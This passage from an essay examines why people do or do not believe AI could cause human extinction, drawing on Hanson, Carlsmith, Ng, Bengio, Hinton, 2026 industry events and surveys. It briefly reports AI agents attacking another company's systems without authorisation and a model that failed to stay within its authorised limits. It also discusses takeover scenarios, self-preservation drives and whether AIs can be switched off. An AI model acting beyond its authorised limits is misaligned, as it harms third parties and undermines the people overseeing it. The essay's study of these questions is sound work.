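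Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, also explains who worries most. He quotes the researcher Kate Crawford's remark that affluent white men were the loudest voices on the dangers of superintelligence. For centuries such men have justified their position by claiming to be more intelligent than others. They have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears, because they would have to give up either the position or the justification. Cave suggests that people who already live under the rule of supposed superiors might be less concerned.

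Cave is explaining the fear and doesn't claim it is baseless. His suggestion about who feels it may have been reasonable in 2020, but it doesn't fit the polls of 2026. Most American adults in Public First's September survey saw at least a moderate risk, and affluent white men are a small part of that majority. These men may have been the loudest mainly because they had the best access to newspapers. Colonial history also gives the fear some support. Cave writes that superior technology was the colonial powers' means of conquest as well as their excuse for it, and the Tasmanians had good reason to fear the British without knowing Aristotle's ideas.

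### Prejudice

Robin Hanson, the economist who thought human-level AI was at least a century away, accuses believers of treating AIs as people have often treated foreigners. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he calls this "othering", meaning singling out a group for suspicion, exclusion or domination. He thinks some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind. Others, he says, are afraid of change, and their fears "expand to fill the vacuum" because nobody knows what future AIs will be like.

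Hanson doesn't attribute every fear of AI to prejudice. He thinks AI could suddenly take most jobs, though he doesn't consider this the most likely outcome. People who own neither AIs nor the things AIs need, such as land, energy and computer hardware, might then starve unless someone helped them. He proposes insurance that would pay out only if such sudden job losses occurred, from a worldwide portfolio of these assets. But he gives much less than a 1% chance to the scenario that most worried the followers he polled on Twitter, in which one AI rapidly improves itself, acquires new goals and takes over.

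Hanson expects AI to develop quickly but gradually, under ordinary laws and competition. He thinks companies will test their AIs, because they have to pay for any damage the AIs cause, and will design them to fit into jobs that humans do now. He admits that a coalition of AIs might try to seize everything, but says people could do the same. Working adults, for example, could band together, kill all the retired people and take their savings. Hanson thinks they are restrained mostly by fear of punishment and of becoming the next victims, and less by kindness, and he expects similar fears to restrain AIs. He also thinks our fear of AIs could cause a revolt if it leads us to enslave them instead of trading with them.

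The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines this charge at length in "Does AI risk 'other' the AIs?", part of his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He reconstructs it as an argument in three steps:

1. Believers fear future AIs much more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to create a worthless future.
2. Neither of these things is true.
3. So the extra fear is an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

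Hanson's argument depends on the second step, which is a prediction about how AIs will behave. If AIs were more likely to kill everyone, it wouldn't be prejudice to fear them more. Hanson therefore has to show that the danger is small before he can call the fear prejudice, so he can't use the charge of prejudice as evidence about the danger.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't shown this. A company can train an AI to do a human job without giving it human values. And retired people are safe partly because the police are stronger than any gang of workers. If AIs held most of the power, it isn't clear who would punish them.

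Carlsmith also says that committed believers such as Yudkowsky fear what a mind might do, not what it is made of, and are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can be happy. He gives the example of Bob, who differs from you in that he likes to murder. If Bob is about to gain a lot of power, you may reasonably protect your babies and try to restrain him. Carlsmith grants that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for murderous ones, and he wants us to be very wary of doing it again. But tolerance has never required ignoring every difference, and we already rely on some differences when we accept eating apples but not babies, or owning laptops but not slaves.

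One way to look for prejudice would be to ask a believer how much she would fear a human dictator with the same powers as a superintelligence and equally unknown goals. If she would fear the dictator much less, she may well be reacting to the fact that the superintelligence is a machine. If she would fear them about equally, she is afraid of unchecked power, a fear that liberals have always encouraged.

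A reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed out that it omits part of Hanson's charge. Prejudiced people tend to see outsiders as all alike, and many takeover stories assume that AIs will act together against us. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they never do, because they don't think of themselves as a group with common interests. Another reader replied that if nobody had managed to make AIs safe, the result for us might be the same even if the AIs didn't unite. Colonial history supports this reply, because the European empires fought one another constantly, but this seldom saved the peoples they colonised.

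Hanson also complains that believers want too much control over the future. He argues that human values have changed enormously since ancient Greece, mostly through competition and technological change rather than careful thought. Even without AI, they will keep changing until our descendants seem as strange to us as any machine. In his view, we shouldn't force our values on whoever comes next, since we are glad the Greeks didn't force theirs on us.

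Carlsmith replies that the important question is whether the Greeks would be glad. If Aristotle would have agreed that slavery is wrong once someone explained why, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with the change. If he is right, Aristotle would still be horrified after hearing the explanation, and we should expect to be horrified by our descendants even if we understood them fully. Anyone who cares what the future is like would then seem to have a reason to control it more.

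This conclusion makes Carlsmith uncomfortable. In Yudkowsky's story, the humans and the machines both want extreme control over the universe, and Carlsmith thinks people have learned, for good reasons, to distrust anyone who wants this. He thinks Hanson is right to notice the problem. The wish for control could lead believers to support dangerous policies even if their fear of AI is justified.

### Self-interest

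In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why people who know a lot about AI warn of extinction. He lists several ways they can benefit from doing so. Companies that train large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors, including those who give their models away. Entrepreneurs have used the danger to attract investors, on the reasoning that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company present its product as the safe one or a politician present himself as humanity's saviour. New rules create customers for anyone who sells help in complying with them, and Ng accuses a prominent backer of a Californian AI safety bill of having this conflict of interest.

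Ng also describes how someone could become an alarmist without lying. A researcher makes a mild remark about the dangers of AI and receives praise and invitations. She puts it more strongly next time. After a few rounds she has a public position, and people tend to stick to what they have said in public. The same thing could happen to someone who is praised for calling the danger nonsense.

The charge that talk of extinction advertises the product is only partly convincing. The extinction argument is mainly that AI can't be controlled, and a company won't tell buyers that about its own product. It might say so about its rivals' products, but then the danger has to be large, yet small enough for one careful company to manage. That position suits an executive who thinks the risk is serious and his own firm responsible, but not Yudkowsky, who called in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide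 shutdown of AI research, which would leave the companies with nothing new to sell.

The charge about competitors is more plausible, because a large company can afford compliance lawyers that a university laboratory can't. But a firm may profit from a rule that is also necessary, so we can't tell from its profits whether the rule is needed. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists because they thought drinking was wrong and the bootleggers because they could sell more of their own alcohol.

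Ng himself warns that anyone's motives are hard to guess. He states his own loyalties to the AI community and open-source software, and says he prefers to argue about policy in terms of its effects.

### What people did in 2026

Motives are easier to judge when people lose something by giving a warning. If a garage owner says your brakes are about to fail and offers to replace them for £400, she may be honest or she may want the money. She is harder to doubt if she tells you to scrap the car, which earns her nothing. In 2026, people at AI companies did several things that we can judge this way.

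In July, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It launched with 1,134 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and later had 1,171. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing progress. They didn't mention extinction, and they asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, so ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) overstated their request a little.

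The letter is consistent with both self-interest and sincere fear. If a government slowed everyone equally, today's leading companies would keep their lead. One signatory, Shengjia Zhao, wrote that the leading laboratories are "very close" to AI that beats the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, a claim that would appeal to investors. But people who were sincerely afraid and believed that no company could stop alone would also ask for a government slowdown. It is also unclear whether all the signatories would gain. John Schulman, the first listed, is chief scientist at Thinking Machines, a young company that might do badly if everyone's position were frozen. On the other hand, signing carried little risk. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, also signed, so his junior colleagues had little reason to fear losing their jobs if they did the same.

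On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The lawyers Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, describe it as a call for the industry to slow down deliberately until safety research catches up, and advise companies on how to make such agreements without breaking competition law. Agreements between rivals to hold back their products are suspect under that law because a cartel would do the same to raise prices. We could therefore infer little about companies' motives from an agreement to slow down. Amodei also committed Anthropic to taking in outside evaluators whether or not others did, according to the news agency ANI. This is better evidence of sincerity because it restricts his own company first, though a reputation for safety is also part of what Anthropic sells.

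Anthropic's next actions look bad for Amodei. Two months after the essay, it released a more powerful model, Claude Fable 5.2, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #194*. A week later it sold shares to the public, according to his *AI #195*. Someone who warned of danger to attract investors would do the same. But Amodei had asked for everyone to slow down together, and if one company stops alone, a less careful one may just take its place. The fact that this defence is convenient for Anthropic doesn't make it false. By early December, Mowshowitz writes in *AI #197*, Amodei had published a second part of the essay, with proposals for legislation and a list of steps Anthropic had already taken by itself.

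OpenAI's pauses fit the commercial account less well. In August the company announced that it had stopped part of its training for two weeks, after its agents attacked another company's systems during a test (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again, the Associated Press reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could have made its technology sound dangerous without delaying a product, and the delays put no burden on its competitors.

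Still, OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, since another attack could have brought lawsuits, new laws and angry customers. But those reasons exist only if the product could do harm, so they support the view that OpenAI took the danger seriously. That danger was an AI exceeding its instructions, which is much less severe than human extinction. The interruption was also short. By 19 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests it had either fixed the problem or lost patience, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

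Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the hardest case for the self-interest account to explain. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. In the week of the share sale he pledged to donate his equity, as Mowshowitz also notes. Someone warning about AI for the money would have waited for the shares to vest. A critic can answer that Coxon gained attention and admiration, which Ng counts among the incentives. But if gaining admiration makes a sacrifice self-interested, then so is nearly every sacrifice that other people hear about, and the explanation no longer predicts anything.

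Coxon's example doesn't show why other people stayed. Some may privately agree with him and think they can do more good from inside, and others may stay for the salary. His example also doesn't rule out Ng's account of the researcher whose views grow stronger with each round of praise, because she would sincerely believe what she said and might resign too.

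## The believers' account, and the psychology of dismissing the risk

Coxon's sacrifice suggests that he meant what he said, but it doesn't explain how he came to believe it. Believers usually explain their belief by saying that AI's abilities are growing quickly and that nobody knows how to control something much more capable than we are. People who used to think otherwise are especially useful to study because we can ask what happened just before they changed their minds.

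### Two pioneers who became worried

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. In August 2023 he published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay about how he came to fear the results of his own work.

For most of his career Bengio thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He expected AI to do a lot of good long before it became dangerous, and he doubted that anyone could design safety measures for machines that would probably work quite differently from his. He had read the argument for worrying in a draft of *Human Compatible* (2019), in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that we could lose control of superhuman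 AI. Bengio says he understood the argument intellectually but didn't take in what it meant for his career, and that he was "somehow looking the other way".

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 reasoned noticeably better, although he thinks its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training. This surprised him because he and others had argued that deliberate reasoning required something existing methods lacked, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away. After reading more about safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

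Bengio found this painful to accept. He told TIME it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb. He thought constantly about his 20-month-old grandson. According to El HuffPost's *El arrepentimiento del 'padrino' de la IA al mirar a su nieto* (2026), he also had to go against colleagues who would have preferred not to hear about the dangers. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he writes that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

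Bengio thinks that he and others ignored the danger partly because people want to see themselves as good, and it hurts to learn that their work may be destructive. That may be true, but someone with no stake in AI research could also have found his old reasons for calm convincing in 2019. His attachment to his work can't explain why he changed his mind, since he was just as attached to it in 2023. It could have delayed the change, though nobody can say by how much. LeCun had a similar career to protect and saw the same systems, and he still thinks that today's AI poses no catastrophic risk, according to HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai* (2026).

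The same article reports that Bengio's outlook has since improved. Three years earlier he had felt desperate because he had no idea how to solve the problem. Since founding LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, he has become very confident that people can build systems without hidden goals. But in September 2026 he still warned that humanity was "losing control" of AI, according to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*. The two views are consistent if he thinks that safe AI is possible but that the leading companies aren't building it.

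Hinton's change of mind came at about the same time. The blog New Savanna (2015) quotes a November 2015 *New Yorker* account of a conversation between him and Nick Bostrom. Hinton said that he didn't expect AI before 2070 and that governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was then doing the research, Hinton answered that he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". So he could continue his work without persuading himself that it was harmless.

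But he had "kind of ignored" the possibility of extinction, he says in an interview with Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*. For 49 of his 50 years in the field he assumed that brains were better than the computer models that imitated them. What shocked him was that PaLM, a language model at Google, could explain why a joke was funny. He began to suspect that digital intelligence might be the better kind. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* (2023), sets out his reasons:

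- Language models have far fewer connections than a brain, yet by his estimate they know a thousand times as much as a person does.
- Many copies of a model can run at once, and whatever one copy learns, the others can have immediately. A physicist who wants to share what she knows has to teach it slowly.
- A machine that can set its own subgoals will soon discover that having more control helps with almost any goal.

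Hinton told Lazarus that he hadn't been able to sleep for months. He also left Google, though this was probably a smaller sacrifice than it would have been for a younger man, since he was 75 and found the technical work increasingly hard. He added that people who work for a company censor themselves even if nobody tells them to, and that he wanted to say what he believed.

Journalists have tended to turn both men's experiences into stories of remorse, which are more compelling than stories about someone who thinks he made a sensible choice that may turn out badly. Fortune (2023) reported that Hinton regretted his life's work, but he told Lazarus, "I don't really have regrets", explaining that the benefits had seemed certain and the risks remote when he chose it. In January 2026 he said that he was very sad about how dangerous AI had become but would make the same decisions again, according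 to The Indian Express' *‘They will wipe us out’*, whose headline still described him as regretting his life's work. Bengio complains that a BBC headline described him as feeling "lost" over his life's work, which he never said.

### A believer who stopped worrying

The blogger behind The Deep Dish changed his mind in the other direction. He became a believer after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016. He didn't expect to contribute anything himself, but he was glad clever people were working on the problem. By 2025 his p(doom), for which he gives no figure, had "dropped off a cliff". The progress that alarmed Bengio and Hinton had impressed him too. He had stopped dismissing ChatGPT as a very good autocomplete because language models could solve problems that weren't in their training data.

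His idea of what makes a mind dangerous changed. He now thinks intelligence, the ability to solve many kinds of problem, is separate from agency, which he traces to the struggle to stay alive. Even an amoeba has to keep its chemistry within certain limits or die. A language model loses nothing when it makes a mistake, so in his view it can't want anything and can only act out the goals of the people who design and use it. He also thinks current AI lacks creativity, which he defines, following the physicist David Deutsch, as the ability to come up with new explanations. He expects AI to help improve its successors, but he doesn't expect it to make the leaps to superintelligence without human help.

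His remaining argument is against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Deutsch holds that whoever can explain things can also find good moral explanations, so a machine more advanced than us would be morally better. Readers objected that humans can explain things too, yet have killed about two trillion animals since factory farming began. The blogger grants that even an AI that eventually became wise might do serious damage first. This is a large concession, because humanity would have to survive that damage to benefit from the AI's wisdom.

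His argument about agency also looks weaker than it did in 2025. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026 without authorisation. The blogger could reply that the agents were still working on a task that people had set them. But believers fear machines that pursue a goal by means we would forbid, and such a machine could be dangerous even if it doesn't want anything the way an amoeba wants food. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge AI by what it can do, as Bengio and Hinton mostly do, or by what it is, as the blogger does.

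He mentions no personal loss and introduces his new conclusions with the word "Happily", so a believer might suspect wishful thinking. The blogger dislikes this kind of argument, even when it favours him. He says he is embarrassed by fellow sceptics who rely on "Bulverisms", C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. The blogger's example is the claim that technologists have reinvented religion.

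### How believers explain disbelief

Believers give many reasons why other people don't worry. Most of these reasons come from campaigners, and hardly any from research on people who dismiss the risk. *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, for example, is a guide by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. PauseAI assumes the danger is real and wants to help its supporters persuade people who doubt it.

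**Fear of looking foolish.** According to PauseAI, people laughed when someone first raised extinction by AI at the White House, and that kind of reaction makes the next person less willing to mention it. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has said it was once "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". Fear of looking foolish explains why people stay silent better than it explains why they doubt the risk, though people who never hear a colleague worry may conclude there is nothing to worry about.

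**Deference to others.** In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three quarters of those who sat alone reported it, but only a tenth of those who sat with two people who had agreed to ignore it. Believers think something similar happens at AI conferences, where a young researcher sees that her senior colleagues look relaxed and cuts the slides about extinction from her talk. PauseAI adds that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers, and that about 1,000 people first shut down their computers. But an explosion in your own building is much better evidence of danger than a forecast, so calm about AI needn't have the same cause.

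**The lack of a mental image.** People who ask how AI would kill everyone often get an abstract answer, such as that chimpanzees can't control humans. They can't picture the event, so it doesn't feel real. Those who can picture it often get the image from a film, and PauseAI points out that in most films the hero outsmarts the machine.

**Career and money.** The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. Believers suspect that such people overlook the danger because their careers and income depend on AI. But these people also knew the technology best, and they had reason for doubt in 2015, when robots could barely open doors.

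Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, uses the term "pessimism aversion" in *The Coming Wave* (2023) for the tendency to ignore or play down accounts of the future that seem too dark. He thinks it is especially common among people in secure and powerful positions. Unlike the fear of ridicule, it would affect even someone reading alone. Suleyman bases this on what he has seen in his own career, and only surveys could show how common the tendency is.

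PauseAI also counts as psychological obstacles some facts that a sceptic would call evidence, such as that every past prediction of the end of the world has been wrong and that most new technologies have done more good than harm. A person who doubts the extinction claim for these reasons may be giving them too much weight, but calling her reasoning a bias doesn't answer it, because it is based on facts about the past.

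Such explanations can easily be used to account for either fear or dismissal of the risk. PauseAI, for example, says people are so proud of human intelligence that they can't accept that a machine might surpass it, and so dismiss the danger. Stephen Cave used the same pride to explain why affluent white men are afraid. If pride can produce both alarm and indifference, it explains little about why a given person feels one and not the other.

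People can also disagree about a danger without being biased. Bengio recalls a 1939 dispute between two physicists about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Enrico Fermi put the chance at 10% and thought the cautious thing was to play it down, because he was careful about what he claimed, as scientists should be. Leo Szilard was more concerned about what might happen, so he thought it was cautious to assume the reaction would occur and prepare for it. Two AI researchers who both put the risk at 10% could likewise sound like a sceptic and a believer because they differ about what caution requires.

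### Why people build what they fear

Some people believe in the danger and build AI anyway. Suleyman, for example, was running an AI company when his book came out. The simplest explanation is that each expects someone else to build it if they don't, and wants to get rich in the meantime. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had held back because he didn't want to make *Terminator* real, but then decided it was happening anyway and he would rather take part than watch. Hinton believes that Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would "rather have the money", according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing* (2026).

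Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think this explanation is partly right but overstated. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they put more weight on habit. Engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below 1 in 100,000. A 10% chance of catastrophe is 10,000 times higher, yet AI researchers discuss such figures casually. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them with anaesthetists, who for more than two decades accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 patients because this seemed low by the standards of surgery. In the 1980s, simple monitoring rules cut the rate about a hundredfold.

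Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that some executives don't really believe what they say. They borrow the economist Bryan Caplan's phrase "missing mood" for the absence of the feelings that should go with a belief. Someone who jokes that AI will probably end the world, but that there will be great companies first, doesn't sound like he expects his friends to die. Believers often cite executives' alarming estimates, but these are weak evidence if the executives don't mean them. Yudkowsky and Soares partly accept this, since they say the numbers may be nonsense and rest their case on other arguments.

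Their remaining explanation is that people who thought in 2015 that superintelligence would be very hard to control didn't found OpenAI, leaving that to people who had convinced themselves that things would be fine. This is plausible, and believers are self-selected too. Most people who spend their lives warning about AI found the danger convincing before they started, so neither they nor the founders of AI companies have opinions typical of everyone who has considered the question.

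Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers are often unreasonably hopeful about their pet solutions, and give the example of Linus Pauling, a double Nobel laureate who promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for cancer. Bengio takes the danger seriously, but he also became more hopeful while working on a solution of his own. He may have good technical reasons, but we would have to examine his method to find out.

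### Where the two sides differ

Most explanations of belief have a counterpart for disbelief.

| What influences people | How it could lead to belief | How it could lead to disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Imagination | A vivid story makes extinction seem likely | Without a picture, or with one from a film, extinction seems unreal |
| The limits of foresight | Long arguments feel like knowledge of the future | A long record of survival feels like a guarantee |
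| Comfort | One great danger gives life order and purpose | Life will go on as normal |
| Other people's opinions | A community admires those who see the danger | Colleagues laugh at those who mention it |
| Self-image | Believers can see themselves as saving the world | Researchers don't want to have endangered it |
| Money | Alarm attracts investors and grants | Salaries and shares depend on building AI |

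People can make much more money building AI than warning about it. In September 2026 Canada and Germany awarded LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, a large sum for a non-profit, according to The Straits Times. But the interviewer in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) points out that when Anthropic sold shares to the public, many of its employees became millionaires and some became billionaires. Each of those billionaires has more than three times what LawZero received. Hinton also notes that far more people work on improving AI than on keeping it under control, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Why Geoffrey Hinton is worried about the future of AI*.

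People earn this money by continuing to build AI, so they have an incentive to adopt any belief that makes building it acceptable. That belief need not be scepticism, since many of Anthropic's employees think AI could be catastrophic. A researcher can tell herself that the risk is tiny, or that it is serious and her company is the one most likely to handle it well. She would stand to lose much more money if she concluded that everyone should stop.

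Nearly everyone would like the extinction claim to be false, so rejecting it also brings immediate relief. Believers have to give up that relief and find comfort elsewhere, perhaps in having a task.

The social pressure has changed over time. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that in 2015 anyone who spoke seriously about extinction by AI got puzzled looks, which they say many people fear more than death. By September 2026, Hinton had told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (NDTV Profit, *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, 2026), and more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked for a way to slow down. An employee at one of those companies may now find it easier to admit worry than Clune did, while in a community like LessWrong it may take more courage to say that the danger is small.

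## What surveys and experiments show about who believes and why

Most of the explanations so far come from people describing their friends, their opponents or themselves. Some researchers have instead asked strangers about the end of the world, AI and their own personalities, and checked which answers correlate. Many of the samples are small, and few of the questions directly concern human extinction by AI, but the results are still evidence against some of the explanations.

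### People who expect the end of the world

The largest of these studies is about the end of the world in general. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then gave it to 1,409 American adults, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. It covers five things:

- how soon the end will come
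- whether humans will cause it
- whether God or another supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will turn out to be good or bad

About a third of the Americans surveyed expected the world to end in their lifetime. Billet told DW that some people take this to mean human extinction, some the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and some the destruction of the Earth.

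Each participant also read about one of five kinds of global risk, then rated how severe it was and whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge part of the national budget. Petrova (2026) reports in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* that people who thought the end was near rated the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who expected humans to cause the end also saw more risk, while those who expected God to cause it were less willing to support extreme measures. These patterns remained when Billet and colleagues took account of neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel low), conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

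These results weaken the comparison between AI believers and people who await a religious prophecy. In AI extinction scenarios, humans build the thing that kills them, and people in this survey who expected humans to cause the end of the world took the dangers seriously. Nonreligious participants also thought the end was further away than religious participants did, and they didn't expect anything good to come of it. Belief in an afterlife may make such thoughts easier to bear, and secular believers in AI extinction don't have that comfort. PsyPost describes five studies in which people who firmly believed in an immortal soul found it easier to accept end-of-the-world scenarios.

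People who thought the end of the world would be good were more willing to tolerate the risks, but also more willing to support extreme action against them. Billet and colleagues say they find this puzzling.

The survey provides little evidence about AI in particular. Only about a fifth of the participants, some 280 people, read about technological risks, and that category included disinformation as well as AI. The results are also correlations, and some may be nearly circular. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within 20 years will say that the end is near, that humans are causing it and that technology is a severe risk. These answers all express one opinion, so they don't show whether a general feeling of doom led to the worry about AI or the other way round.

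### Personality and the fear of AI

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, questioned 402 Americans in June 2023 to study who fears AI. Half of them had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, reports that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". People who were more neurotic or lonelier were more pessimistic about AI's large-scale effects, while people who were more agreeable, more socially confident or more at ease with technology were more optimistic.

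The headline of Hedrih's article is misleading because the survey answers were almost three years old when the article appeared. By October 2025, a majority in the Yahoo News poll thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. The two surveys used different questions, and Guingrich and Graziano recruited their participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. If people who are comfortable with technology think better of AI, a sample from such a site probably understates the public's fear.

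The link with neuroticism is unsurprising, since neurotic people worry more about most things. It may help explain why some people are more afraid than others, but it can't explain why concern among American liberals rose by 19 points between 2023 and 2026, because neuroticism in a large group doesn't rise much in three years. The link with loneliness fits the idea that believing in doom gives people a purpose, but it fits equally well with the idea that lonely people are gloomier about the future in general. Distinguishing these explanations would require asking the same people about several dangers and checking whether loneliness is more strongly linked to fear of AI than to fear of, say, a pandemic.

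*Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity* (Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 159 Americans on Prolific about the singularity. Average fear was 3.38 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the midpoint. Women were somewhat more afraid than men. Fear had no reliable connection with education, political views or programming skill. However, the sample was too small to reliably detect correlations weaker than about 0.16, and four fifths of the participants placed themselves at the political centre or to the left of it.

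If fear of AI fills a gap that religion used to fill, less religious people should be more afraid. In this sample they were, if anything, slightly less afraid, though the correlation between religiosity and fear (0.15) fell just short of statistical significance. More religious people also expected worse consequences from the singularity (0.21). This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of AI is a substitute for religion.

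Coelho and colleagues also fitted a model in which feelings about the singularity lead people to expect good or bad consequences, and those expectations shape their attitudes to AI. But people may equally well be afraid because they expect bad consequences, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. People who were more afraid tended to have worse attitudes to AI (a correlation of −0.30), yet in the model, which separates fear from other feelings about the singularity, more fear goes with better attitudes. Fear and those other feelings are so closely related that the model probably can't separate them reliably.

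The idea that people are drawn to AI doom scenarios because they lack control has had one fairly direct test. *On pessimism aversion in the context of artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 543 people in several countries. It measured "AI pessimism aversion", an overly rosy view of AI much like the one Suleyman describes, and internal locus of control, or how far people think they control their own lives. Those who felt more in control had more positive attitudes to AI, and pessimism aversion accounted for part of this link. Disliking risk made little or no difference.

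A sceptic could take this result to mean that people who feel powerless are drawn to frightening ideas about AI, while a believer could take it to mean that people who feel in charge of their lives assume they will also be able to handle a superintelligence. Neither reading requires compensatory control, because people who expect their own lives to go well may also expect AI to go well. The measure of pessimism aversion overlapped strongly with single questions about whether people liked or disliked AI, so it may not have measured anything distinct from that attitude. Judging whether a view of AI is too optimistic also requires knowing how dangerous AI is.

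### What divides the experts

The public seems to be more worried about extinction than AI researchers are. In polls, about half of Americans said extinction was at least "somewhat likely". The median answer from researchers in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, and someone who gives that answer probably wouldn't describe extinction that way. The polls and the survey asked different questions, though, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

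Among the public, people who are comfortable with technology tend to think better of AI. Among experts, views of AI seem to depend on what they know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, published work or professional experience in machine learning. The most worried were slightly less familiar than the others with standard machine learning and more familiar with research on AI safety.

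Field found that the experts' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people will be able to control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that people may be unable to control. The first group tended to think that AI will have no goals of its own, that people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

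The table gives average agreement with some of the statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
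| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups nearly agree about self-preservation, one of the more dramatic parts of an extinction scenario, but disagree much more about whether people could stop an AI with that drive. Safety researchers made up only about 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came from the fellowship programme where Field did this research.

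Field suspects that many sceptics don't know the literature. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of, or had only heard of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. (The abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but in the results this is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) Among those who knew the research on supervising AIs more capable than people, 15% thought we can always switch an AI off, compared with 41% of the others. But the links are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. It could also exist because worried people read more about safety.

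Field's own experiment gives little support to the idea that ignorance causes doubt. Respondents were randomly assigned one of four texts: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction. None of the texts changed their opinions by a statistically significant amount. The vivid scenario did no better than the *Wired* article, as one would expect if experts are fairly hard to sway with a good story. One respondent complained that a text offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But only 87 people got past the readings, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect. A few minutes' reading also gives people far less knowledge than studying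 a field does.

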